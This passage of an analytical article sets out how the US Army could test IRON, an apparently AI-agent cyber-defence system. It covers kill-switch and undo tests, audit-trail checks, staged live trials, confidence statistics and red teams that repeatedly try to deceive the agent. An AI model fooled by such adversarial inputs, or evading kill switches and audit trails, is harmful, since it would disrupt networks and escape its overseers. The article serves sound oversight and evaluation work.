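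The only review officials have described is Pugh's monthly meeting on progress and obstacles. In August, Pugh seemed doubtful about how much piloting the Army wanted. "We may or may not come out with a pilot," he said, according to AFCEA, adding that the aim was to find real solutions quickly. He told Breaking Defense that AI for cyber defence needs dedicated funding because ARCYBER cannot pay for it from its operating budget alone. A successful pilot could therefore still end for lack of funds.

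A published end date would let outsiders see whether Griffin's pilot had overrun, although it wouldn't guarantee a decision. The Army's new data operations centre, for example, began as a six-month pilot in April 2026. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) reports that in November the Army extended it by 12 months to give senior leaders more time to decide its future.

### Turning the requirements into measurements

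Most of what the Army has asked for is measurable, though it has published no target for any of it.

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Respond in "near real-time" | Time when the action takes effect minus time of the alert |
| Recognise real attacks | Missed attacks ÷ all attacks in the test |
| Recognise false positives | Wrong actions ÷ all actions, and wrong actions ÷ all harmless alerts |
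| Stop pending actions "within seconds" | Time when the last pending action is cancelled minus time when someone uses the kill switch |
| Undo commands | Actions fully reversed ÷ actions the testers tried to reverse |
| Keep a complete audit trail | Actions with a complete ticket ÷ actions in the security tools' own logs |
| Keep token costs down | All running costs ÷ cases resolved correctly |
| Add no new weaknesses | Successful break-ins with IRON minus successful break-ins without it, for the same number of attempts |

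Average response time can hide the cases that matter. If IRON responds in ten seconds in 90 of 100 cases and takes an hour in the other ten, the mean is about six minutes and the median is ten seconds, even though one intruder in ten had an hour to act. A more informative measure would be the share of intrusions that IRON contains before they reach a second machine. Testers should also time each case from the intruder's first recorded action, because the SIEM may spend minutes grouping events before IRON receives anything.

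Missed attacks are easy to count on a test network, where the testers launched the attacks themselves. On the real network, analysts would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts that IRON closed. If IRON closed 9,500 alerts in a day and analysts found three attacks in a sample of 300, the best estimate would be 95 missed attacks that day. The sample would not include attacks that never raised an alert. Those are mainly failures of the sensors, but the Army should count them separately to measure how much of the problem IRON can't solve.

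Evaluators need to report wrong actions both as a share of harmless alerts and as a share of all actions. Because attacks are rare, a system that acts on only 0.5 per cent of harmless alerts may still be wrong in half of its actions. Evaluators also need to measure harm, such as the hours of work people lose. If the system wrongly isolates a server for 30 minutes, its 500 users could lose up to 250 hours of work in total. Wrongly isolating ten laptops for 12 minutes each would lose only two hours, but would count as ten wrong actions instead of one.

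To test the kill switch, the Army could fill every tool's queue with pending orders, including orders for computers that are turned off, then activate the kill switch and turn those computers on. The test fails if any order still takes effect. Testers should repeat this with crashed agents and broken connections, and judge the kill switch by its longest delay, because the system is most likely to be malfunctioning in an emergency.

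To check the undo function, testers would record a computer's settings, let IRON act, reverse the action, compare the settings with the record and check that the user can work again. They need a separate result for each of IRON's seven functions. For example, if testers reversed 95 firewall blocks but failed to reverse five patches, the overall score would be 95 per cent even though undo never worked for patching.

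Evaluators have to check the audit trail against the logs of the tools that carried out the commands, because IRON's records can't show an action it failed to record. An analyst who had no part in the case should then try to explain what IRON did and why, using only the ticket.

Sok worries about a cheap pilot with an "inflated cost at the end", so the measure of cost should cover more than tokens. If IRON handled 1,000 cases for $100 in tokens, but analysts had to redo 200 of them at an hour per case and $50 an hour, the total would be $10,100, of which tokens would make up about one per cent. In its call for base control systems, the Army Contracting Command asks bidders to estimate the total cost of ownership over five years, including licences, hardware and maintenance. The same estimate for IRON should include the analysts' time and the cost of a day with ten times the usual number of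 alerts.

The last measurement in the table requires the same attackers to work on the same network with and without IRON. They should be free to attack the agents, the agents' credentials, the connectors and the ticketing system. One new route to a login server could matter more than 20 minor flaws, so the result should include how serious each break-in was.

The Army should set a separate pass mark for each of these measurements, because a system can do very well on one by failing another. A system that isolated every computer that raised an alert would be fast and miss little, and one that never acted would take no wrong actions. Combining the measurements into a weighted average would not fix this. The control-systems call scores bids that way, giving 45 per cent of the weight to fixing faults and security, 30 per cent to compatibility with old equipment, 15 per cent to the supply chain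 and 10 per cent to handling unexpected conditions. A bid that scored 4 out of 10 for fixing faults and security and 10 for everything else would get 7.3, which the call rates as "Good", although a 4 is "Marginal". If the Army scored IRON this way, cheap tokens could make up for wrongly isolated servers.

### How a sound trial would run

Analysts could begin by replaying past incidents, giving IRON the alerts and logs in the order they arrived and hiding everything that investigators wrote later. They would then compare IRON's verdicts with the investigators' conclusions. Replays are inexpensive, harmless and repeatable, but a recorded intruder can't react to being cut off, and the records identify only the attacks that somebody found. If IRON flagged an intrusion that the original analysts had missed, it would count as a false alarm unless someone looked again.

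A human team attacking a mock network would test the system's responses to attacks. IRON could isolate servers there without disrupting real users, and simulated users would send email and open files so that testers could measure the disruption. The attackers should not work for the vendors. The virtual range where the military's cyber teams already train could host the network.

Here the Army could compare IRON directly with its analysts. It would run each attack three times: against analysts using their present tools, against IRON alone, and against analysts supervising IRON. The two runs with analysts would need different teams of similar skill, because a team that had already seen an attack would recognise it. A fourth run with ordinary playbooks would be worth adding, since simple rules have come close to a trained language model at sorting alerts. The exercise might include only a few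 dozen attacks, enough to expose serious faults but too few to measure how often they occur.

The next step would be to let IRON read alerts from the live network and recommend actions without carrying them out. Attacks would then occur at their real rate, and the Army could check whether IRON's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Analysts should decide each case before they see IRON's recommendation, because otherwise they may agree only out of deference. When an analyst and IRON disagree, a second analyst who doesn't know which verdict came from IRON should settle the case. The second analyst should also recheck some cases where the first analyst and IRON agree, since both could be wrong. With permission, the attack team could plant a few attacks so that testers know the right answer in advance.

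IRON would act on the live network only after that, starting with a mild action such as blocking an outside address for an hour. At randomly chosen sites IRON would act immediately, while at the others it would wait for an analyst's approval. Randomising by site is better than randomising by alert, because intruders move between machines and isolating one laptop may protect its neighbour. The Army should decide beforehand what would stop the trial, such as IRON wrongly isolating a protected server even once. Task Force Lexington's agents have already moved from a sandbox to the real network in a similar way, but no results have been published.

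### Why a clean record may prove little

Suppose IRON takes 300 actions in a trial and every one is correct. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent actions is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that fits a clean record with 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05. The solution is close to

p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 actions, the limit is 1 per cent. If IRON took 10,000 actions a day, that would still allow 100 errors a day.

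| Actions without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a day at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The Army also hasn't said how many actions it expects. At 100 actions a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean one error a day, which might be tolerable for short firewall blocks but not for actions on servers.

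If one action was wrong, the Army would need about 4,700 actions, rather than 3,000, to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the actions are independent, and actions in the same incident usually aren't. If 300 actions came from 30 intrusions and IRON tended to get each intrusion entirely right or entirely wrong, the trial would provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and the limit would be about 10 per cent. Each type of action also needs its own evidence, so testing each of the seven functions 3,000 times would take 21,000 tests.

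Checking 3,000 actions would occupy one person for about a year and a half at an hour each, which is roughly what CrowdStrike's researchers estimate an analyst spends on an alert. Comparing IRON with analysts would also be expensive. If analysts were wrong in 2 per cent of cases and IRON in 1 per cent, the Army would need about 2,300 cases handled by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It's hard to see how a $2.6 million pilot could pay for building the system and for much testing on this scale.

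The Army would learn more for the same money by testing IRON on difficult cases. Perhaps 1 per cent of real alerts involve a shared server, a broken sensor or an administrator using a tool that attackers favour. If IRON handled 300 such cases without an error, its error rate on them would probably be below 1 per cent, so they would cause errors in fewer than one in 10,000 alerts overall. A random sample of 300 alerts would contain only about three such cases. But testers can select only the kinds of difficulty they have thought of, so the Army would still need a random sample to find the others.

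### Attackers who adapt and models that change

These statistics apply to accidental errors, where future cases resemble those in the trial, but an attacker can search for the cases that fail. If each attempt to deceive IRON had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attacker could then reuse a trick that worked, so a fault that affected one alert in 10,000 during the trial might affect every alert in a real attack.

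The attack team should therefore get many attempts, a copy of the product to practise on, and time to change its methods after each failure. The Army could report how often the team succeeds within one, ten and 100 attempts. It should also bring in new attackers from time to time and keep some tests secret from the vendors. A system that the same team had tested for months could do much worse against an attacker with a different goal, as the CAGE defenders did.

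A good result also applies only to the version of IRON that was tested. IRON's behaviour will depend on the language model, its instructions, the connectors, the thresholds and the format of the data. A change to any of these, such as DISA's planned overhaul of the endpoint data systems, could introduce new errors. At 100 actions a day, the Army would need 300 days to collect the 30,000 actions in the last row of the table. AI companies now release new models every few months, so the model might be out of date before the Army had finished measuring it.

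Freezing the model would keep the results valid for longer, but attackers would go on upgrading theirs. A better approach is to run the old and new versions on the same alerts and compare their decisions. If they disagreed on 150 of 10,000 alerts, analysts could review those 150 and fairly quickly tell whether the new version was better. They would not find mistakes that both versions made, but the earlier trial would have given some idea of how common those were. The new version could then make recommendations for a few weeks before the Army let it act.

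The Army can insist on this because President Trump's June order requires government approval for material changes. The agreement with the vendors would need to define "material change" broadly enough to include a new model under the same product name.

### Who should do the testing?

Neither the NSA's call for an independent audit nor the control requirement in Trump's order sets a limit on wrong isolations. The acceptable number depends on what the Army's units can tolerate.

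The Army is buying methods for testing AI. HigherGov's *ARMY OPEN SOLICITATION (AOS)*, a page of machine-written summaries of the standing notice, lists a call for work on AI assurance and on validating autonomous systems. CDO Magazine's *US Army Awards Contract to Develop AI Risk-Detection Software for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a separate $6.3 million contract for software that looks for unpredictable behaviour in such systems. That is more than twice the value of Griffin's two awards. No public document connects either effort to Griffin.

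The people who run the tests should have no stake in the result. The vendors want a production contract, the programme office wants to deliver something quickly, and Pugh has promoted the project in public. ARCYBER has better reasons to be strict, because its staff will have to operate IRON and answer for its mistakes. But it is also building its own agents, so it would be safer for a separate test organisation to decide whether IRON has passed.
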